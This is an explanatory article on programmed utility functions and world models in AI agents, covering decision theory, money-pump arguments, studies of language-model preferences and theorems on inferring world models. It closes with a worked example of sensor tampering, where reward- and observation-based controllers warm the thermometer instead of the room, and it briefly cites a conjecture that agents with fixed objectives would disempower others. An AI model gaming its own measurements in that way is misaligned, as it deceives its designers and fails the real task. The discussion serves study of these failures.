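# Programmed utility functions in AI agents: choosing by a fixed utility and a world model, and deciding under uncertainty about one's own influence

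## What a programmed utility function and a world model are

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. One long-standing way to build an agent is to give it a utility function and a separate world model. The utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent should prefer. The world model represents the current state of the agent's environment and what would follow from each action. The agent uses the model to predict where each available action leads, scores the predictions with the utility function, and takes the action with the highest score. The utility function is programmed, or fixed, if the designers write it in and nothing the agent learns later can change it.

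Most of the mathematics for such agents comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice, and much of the practice comes from control theory, the engineering of self-regulating machines. The design is fairly simple when the agent can predict what its actions do. It is harder when the agent is unsure of its influence, meaning how much its choice affects what happens.

### The agent and its two parts

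A controller that heats one room might read a thermometer and a fuel meter every hour and then set the boiler to off, low or high. The boiler setting is the action, and the pair of readings is the percept. In general, a percept is whatever information reaches an agent from outside. The history is the whole record of actions and percepts so far, written a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ, where a stands for an action and e for a percept.

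The state is the actual condition of the room and its surroundings, including the warmth of the walls, the weather and whether a window is open. No sensor on this controller detects an open window, so the percepts leave part of the state hidden. The controller therefore has a belief, which is a probability for each state the room might be in, given the history. If the room has cooled for two hours with the boiler on high, the probability of an open window goes up.

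A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. "Low if the last reading was under 19 °C, otherwise off" is a complete policy, and an old wall thermostat follows a similar one. The thermostat contains no utility function or world model. An engineer worked out in advance what it should do and built that rule into the switch.

The two-part controller computes the answer itself. Suppose its designers write the utility as U = −(T − 20)² − f, where T is the temperature at the end of the hour and f is the fuel burned (zero units for off, one for low, two for high). The room is at 17 °C. The world model predicts different temperatures for a cloudy morning than for one when the sun will warm the room.

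| Boiler | Dull: predicted T | Dull: utility | Sunny: predicted T | Sunny: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 16 °C | −16 | 20 °C | 0 |
| Low | 18 °C | −5 | 22 °C | −5 |
| High | 20 °C | −2 | 24 °C | −18 |

The controller picks high on the dull morning and off on the sunny one, although nobody has touched the utility function. Now keep the dull-morning predictions and swap in a utility for an empty house, U = −f, in which only fuel counts. The controller picks off again, this time for a completely different reason. Neither part selects an action by itself. The utility function ranks 20 °C above 16 °C but contains nothing about boilers, while the model links boiler settings to temperatures and gives no ground for preferring one temperature to another. (Real predictions come with probabilities, and the agent then has to average utilities over the possible outcomes.)

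Keeping the world model and the utility function separate is practical because evidence bears only on the model. A thermometer reading can show that the model underestimated the sun's effect, but not that 20 °C was the wrong target, because the designers chose that target. The agent can therefore keep correcting its model for as long as it runs while the utility function stays as written. The separation also helps with repairs, because when the room is cold at breakfast, an engineer can check whether the controller predicted the temperature wrongly or scored it wrongly, which is not possible with a bare policy.

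### Utility, reward and value

People often use these three words as if they were interchangeable, and a good deal of confusion about AI agents starts there.

A reward is a number that the agent receives as an input. If the people in the house registered their comfort on a dial, and the controller's task were to collect high readings, those readings would be rewards. The controller would not need an account of what the readings depend on. A utility is a number that the agent computes itself from a predicted or recorded outcome, using a rule it contains. The difference between the two matters most when something interferes with the input.

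The value of a state, or of a history, is the expected utility still to come from there if the agent follows a given policy. A full oil tank adds nothing to the heating controller's utility, which depends only on temperature and fuel burned. But in December, a house with a full tank has a much higher value than the same house with an empty one, because the controller will be able to keep it warm. Value therefore depends on the world model and the policy as well as the utility. As an agent learns what leads to what, its estimates of value can change even though its utility function stays fixed.

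### Where the design comes from

The mathematics of utility functions is older than AI. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered a person choosing among lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with known probabilities. They proved that if the person's preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the person does. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage dropped the assumption that the probabilities are known. From preferences among actions alone, under a longer list of conditions, he derived both a utility function representing the agent's values and a set of probabilities representing its beliefs.

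In both of these theories the preferences come first, and the utility function describes them. AI designers instead write the utility function first, and it determines the machine's preferences. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) made the utility-based agent a standard type, alongside simpler kinds such as the reflex agent, which only maps percepts to actions, and the goal-based agent, which only distinguishes success from failure. A utility function also measures how good each outcome is, so the agent can give up a little warmth to save a lot of fuel.

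In 2000 Marcus Hutter published AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent whose world model is a weighted mixture of every computer program that could be generating its percepts. Each percept consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI discards the programs that do not reproduce the history so far and gives each remaining program q a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations count for more. At each step AIXI considers all the futures up to the end of its lifetime and takes the action with the highest expected sum of rewards under the mixture, assuming that it will choose well at each later step too. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, but researchers have built approximations that use a much smaller class of programs. One of these approximations learned to play a simple version of Pac-Man in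 which part of the game was hidden from it.

AIXI has no utility function in the sense used here, because the quantity it maximises arrives from outside as part of the percept. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) keeps the agent's structure but replaces the sum of rewards with a function U of the complete history of actions and observations, which the agent evaluates itself. A heating controller built like AIXI would maximise the readings from a comfort dial. One built like Dewey's agent would apply its designers' formula to each predicted record of temperatures and fuel use, then choose the action with the highest expected score. The formula still scores recorded readings rather than the actual state of the room.

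### Which systems have this form

Many working machines use a programmed utility function and a world model, though their engineers usually speak of a cost to minimise, which is a utility with the sign reversed. A route planner has a map with travel times as its model and a cost such as total minutes. In model predictive control, a standard method in chemical plants and building heating, the controller simulates several hours ahead, finds the sequence of actions with the lowest cost, carries out only the first action, then repeats the calculation with new measurements. In these systems, an engineer can change the behaviour by editing the lines of code that define the cost function, without changing the model.

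Yann LeCun has proposed a more ambitious design on the same plan, described in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023). A perception module estimates the current state, an actor proposes sequences of actions, and a world model learned from data predicts the states those actions would bring about. A cost module then scores the predicted states. It contains a hard-wired, untrainable intrinsic cost, which represents basic needs such as hunger and pain, and a trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost. The critic's predictions are value in the sense just defined, and the architecture keeps them separate from utility. A short-term memory stores past states with their costs, and a configurator switches the system between tasks by adjusting all the other modules. How fixed the system's preferences would be in practice probably depends on how much the configurator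 is allowed to adjust.

In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts an agent until it collects more reward. Many systems trained this way end up more like the wall thermostat. The reward shapes their policy during training, but the finished policy can run without a reward or an explicit model.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, raise the same issue. In the main stage of training, a program compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of one) with the actual next token, computes an error and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. In an online forum discussion titled *Does a LLM have a utility function?*, one participant argued that the model therefore has an explicitly programmed utility function, under which the best token is the most likely one. Another replied that the error score is used only in training. The parameters stay frozen after deployment,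 so the score can no longer affect what the model does. The reply seems right, and it also applies to later training on human ratings. It would not apply to a system that keeps training while in use, or to one that drafts ten answers, scores each with a separate program and sends the one with the highest score, since the second system computes a utility when it chooses.

A capable system may contain a world model that nobody wrote into it. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) cites recent theory that connects sufficiently general goal-directed behaviour with implicitly learning a world model, under formal assumptions about the goals and environments the agent can handle. This result does not imply that the system also has a separate, readable utility function.

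### Utilities inferred from language models' choices

One can still work in von Neumann and Morgenstern's direction, from choices to a utility function, and ask whether a language model chooses as if it had one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this by writing 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and presenting them in pairs to 23 language models. They asked each model which of two states of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each selected pair twenty times, ten in each order, to cancel out any habit of picking the first option. Their default method selects 2N log₂N pairs for N outcomes, or about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs for 500 outcomes.

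Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model of noisy choice, to these answers. It gives each outcome a utility drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is then Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Choices are more reliable when the two means are further apart. If the answers had no common order, the fitted utilities would fail to predict choices on pairs left out of the fitting. Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of these pairs for OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for random answers. Predictions were more accurate for more capable models, and circular preferences (x over y, y over z, z over x) fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models.

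Some of their tests come closer to the two-part agent. As models grew more capable, the utility they gave a gamble came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. The researchers also invented scenarios, such as a man who works hard and has a 70% chance of promotion. Larger models' utilities for the earlier situation fitted better with their utilities for what it was likely to lead to, much as a full oil tank is valuable for the warmth it will provide. This pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and the largest models named their own highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

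Mazeika and colleagues' finding about exchange rates drew the most attention. They fitted a curve to GPT-4o's utilities for saving different numbers of people and calculated that the model would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the unequal ranking came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o about the same countries on a four-point scale with no middle and on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. GPT-4o again ranked the countries unequally on the four-point scale, but it chose "no preference" for every pair on the five-point scale. The ranking therefore depends on the form of the question, whereas a programmed utility function returns the same number for the same outcome however the query is worded. The result does not rule out a real preference, because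 a model trained to give inoffensive answers might well take the neutral option whenever one is offered, and Mazeika and colleagues had themselves observed that the model may deny such preferences when asked outright.

The 2026 studies disagree about coherence, partly because they measure different things. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose, so its results don't rest only on what models say they prefer. More capable models again had fewer circular preferences, and their preferences were stronger. Almost all of the models preferred questions based on what models write when they can write anything, and the tendency to choose the shorter version of a tedious task was stronger in more capable models.

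Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a harder test. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and rewrote each in seven grades, strengthening what makes it attractive at each grade. A model with stable preferences should choose the statement at least as often, against the same alternative, each time the grade rises. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 41.3% of these seven-step sequences with its reasoning mode off and 58.6% with it on. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, with 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not simply rise with size. The test is severe, as Ajavi and colleagues acknowledge, because a dip from 50% to 48% at one step counts as a failure. Even so, a ranking with almost no cycles over a fixed list can still change erratically when someone improves an item on it. If the agent actually computed a utility function from the features of outcomes, that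 function should handle the improved item too.

The strongest evidence against taking a fitted utility literally comes from testing its effect on behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, so the preferences looked as orderly as before. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Each model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

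A direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models were able to do better work. Stated consequences also had some effect, since quality dropped when success would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman tested only the quality of written work, and a fitted utility might still predict which task a model picks, as the results of Wang and colleagues suggest. But it does not act as a general goal that the model's other behaviour serves.

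This also means that nobody can edit such a utility directly. To change the preferences of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, Mazeika and colleagues retrained it on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. The retrained model matched the assembly's majority on 90.6% of test questions, up from 73.2%. The designers of the heating controller would only need to change one line of code, and the boiler's behavior would change within the hour.

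## How the agent turns utility and model into a choice

The heating controller had only one predicted temperature to score for each boiler setting. When an action has several possible outcomes, the standard rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here s runs over the states the world might be in, P(s) is the agent's probability for each state, and U(a, s) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a in that state. (Decision theorists disagree about whether the choice of a should itself count as evidence about s, but this makes no difference in ordinary cases.)

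### A single choice

A delivery robot can reach a customer by a bridge or by a road. The delivery is worth 100, minus 1 for every minute it takes. The robot's model gives a probability of 0.8 that the bridge is open. The bridge route takes 10 minutes if the bridge is open. If it is closed, the robot has to turn back, and the trip takes 50 minutes in all. The road always takes 25 minutes.

- Bridge: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82
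- Road: 75

The robot takes the bridge. On one trip in five, the bridge will turn out worse than the road would have, but the choice isn't a mistake given what the robot knew.

If p is the probability that the bridge is open, the bridge scores 50 + 40p, which is more than the road's 75 only when p is above 0.625. If a storm warning lowers p to 0.6, the robot takes the road. When an error in the model makes the robot choose the wrong route, it loses more utility the further the true probability is from 0.625. For example, a robot that believes p is 0.65 takes the bridge, which loses 1 on average if the true probability is 0.6 and 17 if it is 0.2.

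Giving an agent a goal and having it maximise the chance of success fails because almost every choice under uncertainty involves a trade-off, and a goal alone doesn't specify any. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of an agent whose goal is to minimise the probability of injury in a car accident. This agent would never get into a car, or even walk along a pavement.

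The expected-utility rule gives each action a single number, so the agent can compare any two actions, and the ranking can't contain a cycle. The units are arbitrary. Doubling every utility and adding 7 changes the original scores to 171 and 157 but leaves the switching point at 0.625.

The spacing between utilities does matter. If the designers scored the 25-minute trip at 85 instead of 75, the three possible trips would keep their order, but the road would now win by 85 to 82. On a scale where the best trip has utility 1 and the worst 0, the road's original score of 75 becomes (75 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.625. This is the switching point, the chance of the best trip at which a gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the road. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utilities by such gambles. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that their theorem fixes a utility function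 u except that one can replace it with au + b, where a is positive.

### Many steps

Most tasks take more than one action, and the first action is only as good as what the agent does next. The mathematician Richard Bellman dealt with this in the 1950s by writing the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × [u(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

For each action a available in state s, the agent averages over the possible next states s′. It counts each one as the utility u gained in getting there plus the value of s′ multiplied by γ, a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The Bellman equation sets the value of s equal to the highest of these averages.

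Suppose an agent can step left or right in a corridor of five cells. Entering the last cell is worth 10 and ends the task, nothing else is worth anything, and γ is 0.9. From cell 4, one step right earns 10, so cell 4 has a value of 10. Cell 3 is one step further away, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Cells 2 and 1 have values of 8.1 and 7.29. Once the agent has these values, it can choose each step by comparing the neighbouring cells and moving towards the higher value, without planning across the whole corridor.

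Suppose the floor is slippery, so that a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise the agent stays where it is. For cell 4, the equation becomes V = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V = 8 / 0.82, or about 9.76. The same calculation works for the other cells and for other floors.

| Chance that a move succeeds | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
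| 0.8 | 6.60 | 7.52 | 8.57 | 9.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 2.49 | 5.26 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values fall as the agent's influence weakens, but the direction stays the same until the influence is exactly zero, when all actions tie. So the agent can choose correctly here without knowing how well its moves work, as long as it knows that they sometimes work.

That changes if trying to move reduces utility. Suppose each attempt drains battery worth 0.1 of utility, resting drains none, and moves succeed one time in fifty. In cell 4, an attempt gains 0.2 on average, more than the 0.1 it uses, so the agent keeps trying. In cell 3, success would only get the agent to cell 4, which now has a value of about 0.85. A one-in-fifty chance of that is worth less than the 0.1 an attempt uses, so the agent rests.

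In larger problems, a program can solve the equations by setting every value to zero and applying the Bellman equation to every state repeatedly. With a success rate of 0.8, the value of cell 4 rises from 0 to 8, then 9.44, then 9.70, and approaches 9.76. When part of the state is hidden, the same equation applies to the agent's beliefs instead of to states, but this is much harder to compute because there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

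### Where the ranking gives out

When two actions have the same score, the expected-utility rule allows either, so the agent needs another way to choose, such as picking at random or taking the first action on its list. Rare ties are harmless, but a utility function that gives the same value to most of what the agent can do leaves its behaviour to a tie-breaking rule that the designers may hardly have thought about. For example, if a delivery robot's utility function records only whether the parcel arrives by midnight, every route certain to meet that deadline scores the same, including one through the customer's flower beds. Infinite utilities also produce ties, since any two actions with some chance of an infinite gain have the same expected utility.

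Some pairs of outcomes may also have no ranking. Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither. If they are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make them prefer the egg. If they still prefer neither, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

A numerical utility function can't contain such a gap. The egg and the album each get a number, and if the numbers are equal, the smallest addition to one side breaks the tie. Designers who program a utility function therefore have to settle every comparison the agent might face, including those on which they have no opinion.

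### Searching ahead

Even when the utilities are finite and complete, there may be too many futures to score. Agents that plan usually explore them with a tree search, in which each branch is one way things could go. The search takes the best branch where the agent acts and averages over the branches where the outcome depends on chance.

Suppose the delivery robot can spend one minute driving past a sign that shows whether the bridge is open. If the bridge is open, the robot will take it and arrive after 11 minutes. If not, it will take the road and arrive after 26. Checking the sign scores 0.8 × 89 + 0.2 × 74 = 86, which is higher than the 82 for taking the bridge without checking and the 75 for taking the road. To calculate that score, the robot first had to work out what it would do after reading the sign.

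The search tree grows quickly with depth. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are nearly two billion ways to play the next six moves, three by each side. Programs therefore stop at some depth, use an estimate of the position's value in place of the rest of the tree, and spend most of their time on the branches that look promising. An agent with a correct utility function and a correct model can still choose badly if its estimate is wrong where the search stops.

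An agent can learn its model. DeepMind's MuZero (2020) learned to play Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level by searching in a model built from its own games. The model predicted the reward, the value of the position and the moves worth trying, which was all the search needed, without reproducing the board.

Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), does most of its planning during training, before it acts. A large neural network learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play to predict the next video frames from the earlier ones and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. It also learned to imitate the players and to predict the reward for tasks such as collecting wood. The researchers then trained the agent by trial and error inside the network's predictions, without letting it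 play the actual game. Finding a diamond takes more than 20,000 actions in a row. The agent found one in under 1% of its attempts in the real game, but no earlier agent had done so from recordings alone. Its policy already reflects the comparisons of possible futures made during training, so the finished agent does not compare futures before each action.

### Do capable agents have to maximise expected utility?

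Designers built each agent described so far to maximise a score. According to a well-known argument, any sufficiently capable agent will end up acting as if it maximised expected utility, however it is built. If this were true, we could predict a good deal about future AI systems.

The argument relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which has four conditions. Completeness means that the agent either prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse its preference between them. Continuity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers a gamble between A and C to B when the chance of A is high enough, and prefers B when that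 chance is low enough. An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it maximised expected utility. The argument also relies on the claims that an agent that breaks any condition will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain, and that capable agents will avoid this.

Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an academic with three possible contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. She prefers each title to the one just below it, because the prestige matters more to her than the small loss in pay, but she prefers the lowest title to the highest because it pays so much more. She starts as a full professor, and the dean offers her three swaps at $20 each: full for assistant, assistant for associate, and associate for full. She accepts all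 three and ends up with her original contract, having paid $60.

An academic who knows all the offers in advance can avoid this money pump. She sees that taking the associate post would lead her to pay for the full professorship again, so she stops at the assistant post, which she prefers to her original contract. Gustafsson answers with a pump that works on people who look ahead. The dean first offers to let her keep the full professorship permanently for a small fee. If she refuses, he offers the associate post, and if she refuses that too, the assistant post. She knows that she would accept the last offer if it came, and that she would therefore accept the second, since she prefers associate to assistant. At the start, then, she is choosing between paying a fee for the full professorship and ending up as an associate professor. She pays the fee, although she could have kept the same contract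 for nothing by refusing all three offers.

This is a strong case against circular preferences, but the larger argument needs a money pump for every condition. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds that the larger argument fails at this step and at two others.

Continuity is the axiom that lacks a money pump. An agent that would give up a penny to avoid any chance of some terrible outcome, even one in a trillion, violates continuity. Its preference looks odd, but the agent doesn't lose for certain, because its penny removes the risk. Gustafsson agrees that continuity has only something close to a money pump.

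Thornley's objection concerns completeness. Suppose an agent with a preferential gap between the egg and the album owns the egg, swaps it for the album, then swaps the album for the same egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar. Thornley points out that the agent can prevent this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It would then keep the album, because it likes the egg minus a dollar less than the egg it gave up. He proves that the rule never forces the agent to act against a preference if the agent can see the offers coming and its strict preferences are transitive.

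Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind because he thinks a rational choice depends only on the options still open, not on those the agent has passed up. That may be a reasonable demand on people, but the question about AI is what machines will do, and a programmer can easily give a machine a list of the options it has refused. A defender of completeness could also reply that the agent's trades in any single run fit some complete ranking, such as one in which the album is worth more than the cheaper egg. But if the agent had started with the album, the same rule might have produced trades that fit only a different ranking, so neither ranking could be used to predict what it does next time. Bales suspects that the pump for completeness does succeed when the aim is only to predict behaviour, though he doesn't argue for this.

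Bales also doubts that capable agents will avoid every money pump. Companies face hard competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no member's own preferences are circular. Presumably nobody exploits this often enough for it to matter. Swindlers usually rely on false information or superior knowledge, and consistent preferences don't protect against either. Making a system consistent also takes effort that developers could use to teach it more about finance, for example, and no computer can maximise exactly over a detailed description of the world. Bales notes that the link between intelligence and consistency is also unclear, since many animals come closer than humans do to meeting the conditions for consistency.

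His last objection is that we would learn almost nothing from the conclusion even if it were true. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent may have circular preferences, or it may value a banana most at one o'clock, a carrot most at two and an apple most at three. If we can choose the utility function after seeing what the agent does, any sequence of actions maximises some expected utility. To predict what an agent will do, we need limits on what its utility function can be, and the money-pump argument does not provide them.

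The argument therefore fails as a proof, but Bales accepts as plausible a weaker version in which pressure to perform well pushes systems somewhat closer to expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations that they meet often or in which someone is likely to exploit them. Levine makes a similar claim about competition among agents and adds that reinforcement learning trains systems on an explicit numerical objective. This would fit the drop in circular preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found in more capable language models. None of this affects an agent with a programmed utility function, which meets the conditions because its designers built it to, at least as long as it can finish the calculation.

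### The case against a single utility function

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley argues that in some settings designers should not give an agent a single utility function, even though they could. He is concerned with systems that affect who lives and how well, such as one that divides doctors' time among patients. His evidence comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different numbers of people.

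One theorem he cites, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, goes roughly as follows. The starting point is a population of very happy people. Making them all slightly happier and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living seems no worse, since everyone already there gains and the newcomers have lives worth living. Giving everyone in this larger population the same low but positive level of welfare also seems no worse, if the number of people at the bottom was large enough. Raising everyone's welfare by the same small amount is then clearly better. But most people also believe that the original population was at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. These four judgements form a cycle, so no utility function can be consistent with all of them.

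Eckersley proposes to keep the judgements and give up certainty about the ranking. One way is to let the agent treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. He proves that one incomparable pair is never enough, because the remaining steps of the circle together would still rank that pair. At least two of the steps have to become uncertain.

The other way is to have the agent assign a probability to each possible ranking. Every ranking breaks the circle somewhere, so the chances of breaking each of the four steps must add up to at least 1. At least one step therefore has at least a 25% chance of being wrong, or 1/k for a circle of k steps. Such an agent could be designed to act only when one option is clearly likely to be best, and otherwise ask a person.

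Eckersley considers several replies. An AI system could learn its values from people instead of having them written in, but a complete ranking learned this way must still break the circle. A more serious reply is that one of the four judgements is mistaken. Some philosophers accept that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such an answer into a powerful system while people disagree so much about it. This objection concerns caution and politics, and doesn't show that a single utility function is incoherent.

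Eckersley's alternative also depends heavily on the decision rule. Suppose an agent is 70% sure of utility function U₁ and 30% sure of U₂, and it maximises 0.7U₁ + 0.3U₂. The sum is itself a single utility function, so the agent has still settled every comparison and must violate one of the four judgements. The uncertainty makes a difference only if the agent uses it in some other way, such as stopping to ask. His paper ends by conjecturing, without proof, that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives mostly won't.

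### What an agent's choices reveal about its model

The money-pump argument tries to derive a utility function from an agent's competence. A newer group of theorems also starts from competence but takes the agent's goals as known and derives a world model. These theorems have a stronger basis because they depend on how well the agent actually performs, not on how it would respond to unlikely offers.

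Suppose an observer applies this method to the delivery robot, knowing its utility function and the times for the road and the open bridge, but not how long the trip takes when the bridge is closed. The observer varies the chance that the bridge is open, tells the robot the new figure each time and watches which route it takes. The robot switches routes at 0.625, where the two routes must have equal expected utility. If x is the utility of finding the bridge closed, then 0.625 × 90 + 0.375 × x = 75. This gives x = 50, or a trip of 50 minutes, which the observer has inferred from the robot's choices without the robot reporting it.

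*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) generalizes this kind of reasoning in a proof. The proof covers an agent that makes one decision in an environment that researchers can alter, for example by fixing a variable or hiding something from the agent. For each alteration, the agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. If the regret is always zero, the agent's policies are enough to work out the whole causal structure behind the utility, meaning which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. If the regret is small, the policies are enough to work out an approximate version, which may miss some weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

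The proof covers almost all environments, except some very finely balanced ones. It also requires that the agent's decision doesn't change the parts of the environment its utility depends on. The delivery example meets this condition because the robot's route doesn't affect whether the bridge is open, but the corridor example doesn't, because the agent's whole task there is to change its own position.

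Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result that does cover tasks like the corridor. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states stay constant. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n smaller goals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer who knows only the agent's policy can then estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

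√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a move works with probability 0.8 and an agent performs perfectly on sequences of 51 goals, the error is at most 0.08. If the agent succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible agent, the bound rises to 0.16. So an agent that usually fails can still reveal an accurate model if its tasks are long. But for a rare transition with a probability of 0.01, the bound for the perfect agent is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

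The observer gets the estimate from a series of bets. Suppose a robot can walk up and down a slippery corridor, and its goal is to try to step right from cell 3 ten times and succeed either more than k times or at most k times. Its first action commits it to one of the two. If each step works with probability 0.8, the chance of more than 7 successes is about 68%, and the chance of more than 8 is about 38%. A competent robot therefore bets on "more" when k is 7 and on "at most" when k is 8, which puts its implied probability of a successful step near 0.75. With a hundred attempts, the robot's bet changes between k = 79 and k = 80, and the estimate improves to 0.795.

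Richens and colleagues also show that an agent whose goals concern only the next step needs no world model. They construct an agent that chooses perfectly among such goals whatever the true value of a transition probability, so that value can't be inferred from its choices. The wall thermostat can work without a model because it never has to plan a sequence of actions.

An experiment tested the method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its errors shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

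This result goes further than Savage's theorem, which can assign beliefs, even completely false ones, to anyone with orderly preferences. Here the recovered probabilities are close to the true ones, because the agent could not have succeeded otherwise. But the result shows only that the policy contains this information. As Richens and colleagues say explicitly, it does not show that the agent consults a model when it acts. Dreamer 4's finished policy, for example, could contain a great deal of information about Minecraft without simulating anything.

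Requiring an agent to do well on every goal is demanding, since real systems tend to be excellent at some tasks and hopeless at others. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces this requirement with a limit on average regret over a set of test goals and allows the agent to choose partly at random. The proof again uses bets. Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3. An agent whose success rate is 5% below the best possible rate chooses the wrong side at most about 9% of the time, so its choices still show which side is more likely to win.

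This weaker assumption gives a weaker guarantee. In Nayebi's theorem, the bound on the average error has one part that shrinks as the tasks get longer and another that depends on the average regret and doesn't shrink. With an average regret of 5%, the bound never falls below about 0.05, however long the tasks are. Under the stricter assumption of Richens and colleagues, longer tasks can make the error arbitrarily small.

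Nayebi also extends the approach to agents that can't see the whole state. These agents need memory to achieve low regret, because they can't treat alike two histories that call for clearly different predictions. A heating controller that does well in a house where someone might have left a window open must somehow remember that the room has been cooling with the boiler on high. Low regret doesn't reveal the underlying transition probabilities, however, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations.

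These agents also need not know what would have happened on a particular occasion if they had acted differently. A perfect record of what each action tends to cause is not enough to determine this, and Nayebi proves that even an optimal policy does not determine it in general.

All of these theorems take the agent's goals as given. Without that assumption the method fails because, as Levine points out, the same behaviour is compatible with many combinations of goals and beliefs. A robot that always takes the bridge might value speed and believe the bridge is very likely to be open. It might equally value crossing bridges, in which case we could learn nothing from its choices about how long the road takes.

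## What the utility is computed from

The expected-utility rule works the same way whether the utility function takes a reward, an observation or a state of the modelled world as its input. The choice of input matters a great deal once an agent can interfere with its own sensors.

Suppose a heating controller in a cold room can run the boiler, switch on a small lamp beside the thermometer, or do nothing. The lamp warms the thermometer but not the room. Warmth is worth 10, and the designers can program that in three ways. In the reward design, a circuit on the thermometer sends the controller the number 10 whenever the reading is warm. In the observation design, the controller receives the reading, and its own formula gives 10 for a warm one. In the state design, the formula gives 10 if the world model predicts that the room will be warm. All three designs subtract 3 for running the boiler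 and 1 for switching on the lamp.

| Action | Reading | Room | Reward design | Observation design | State design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler | warm | warm | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Lamp | warm | cold | 9 | 9 | −1 |
| Nothing | cold | cold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two designs pick the lamp and leave the room cold. The third picks the boiler, and prefers doing nothing to using the lamp. It doesn't need a second thermometer, because its model includes the lamp and so predicts a warm reading in a cold room, and its utility formula uses only the room's temperature.

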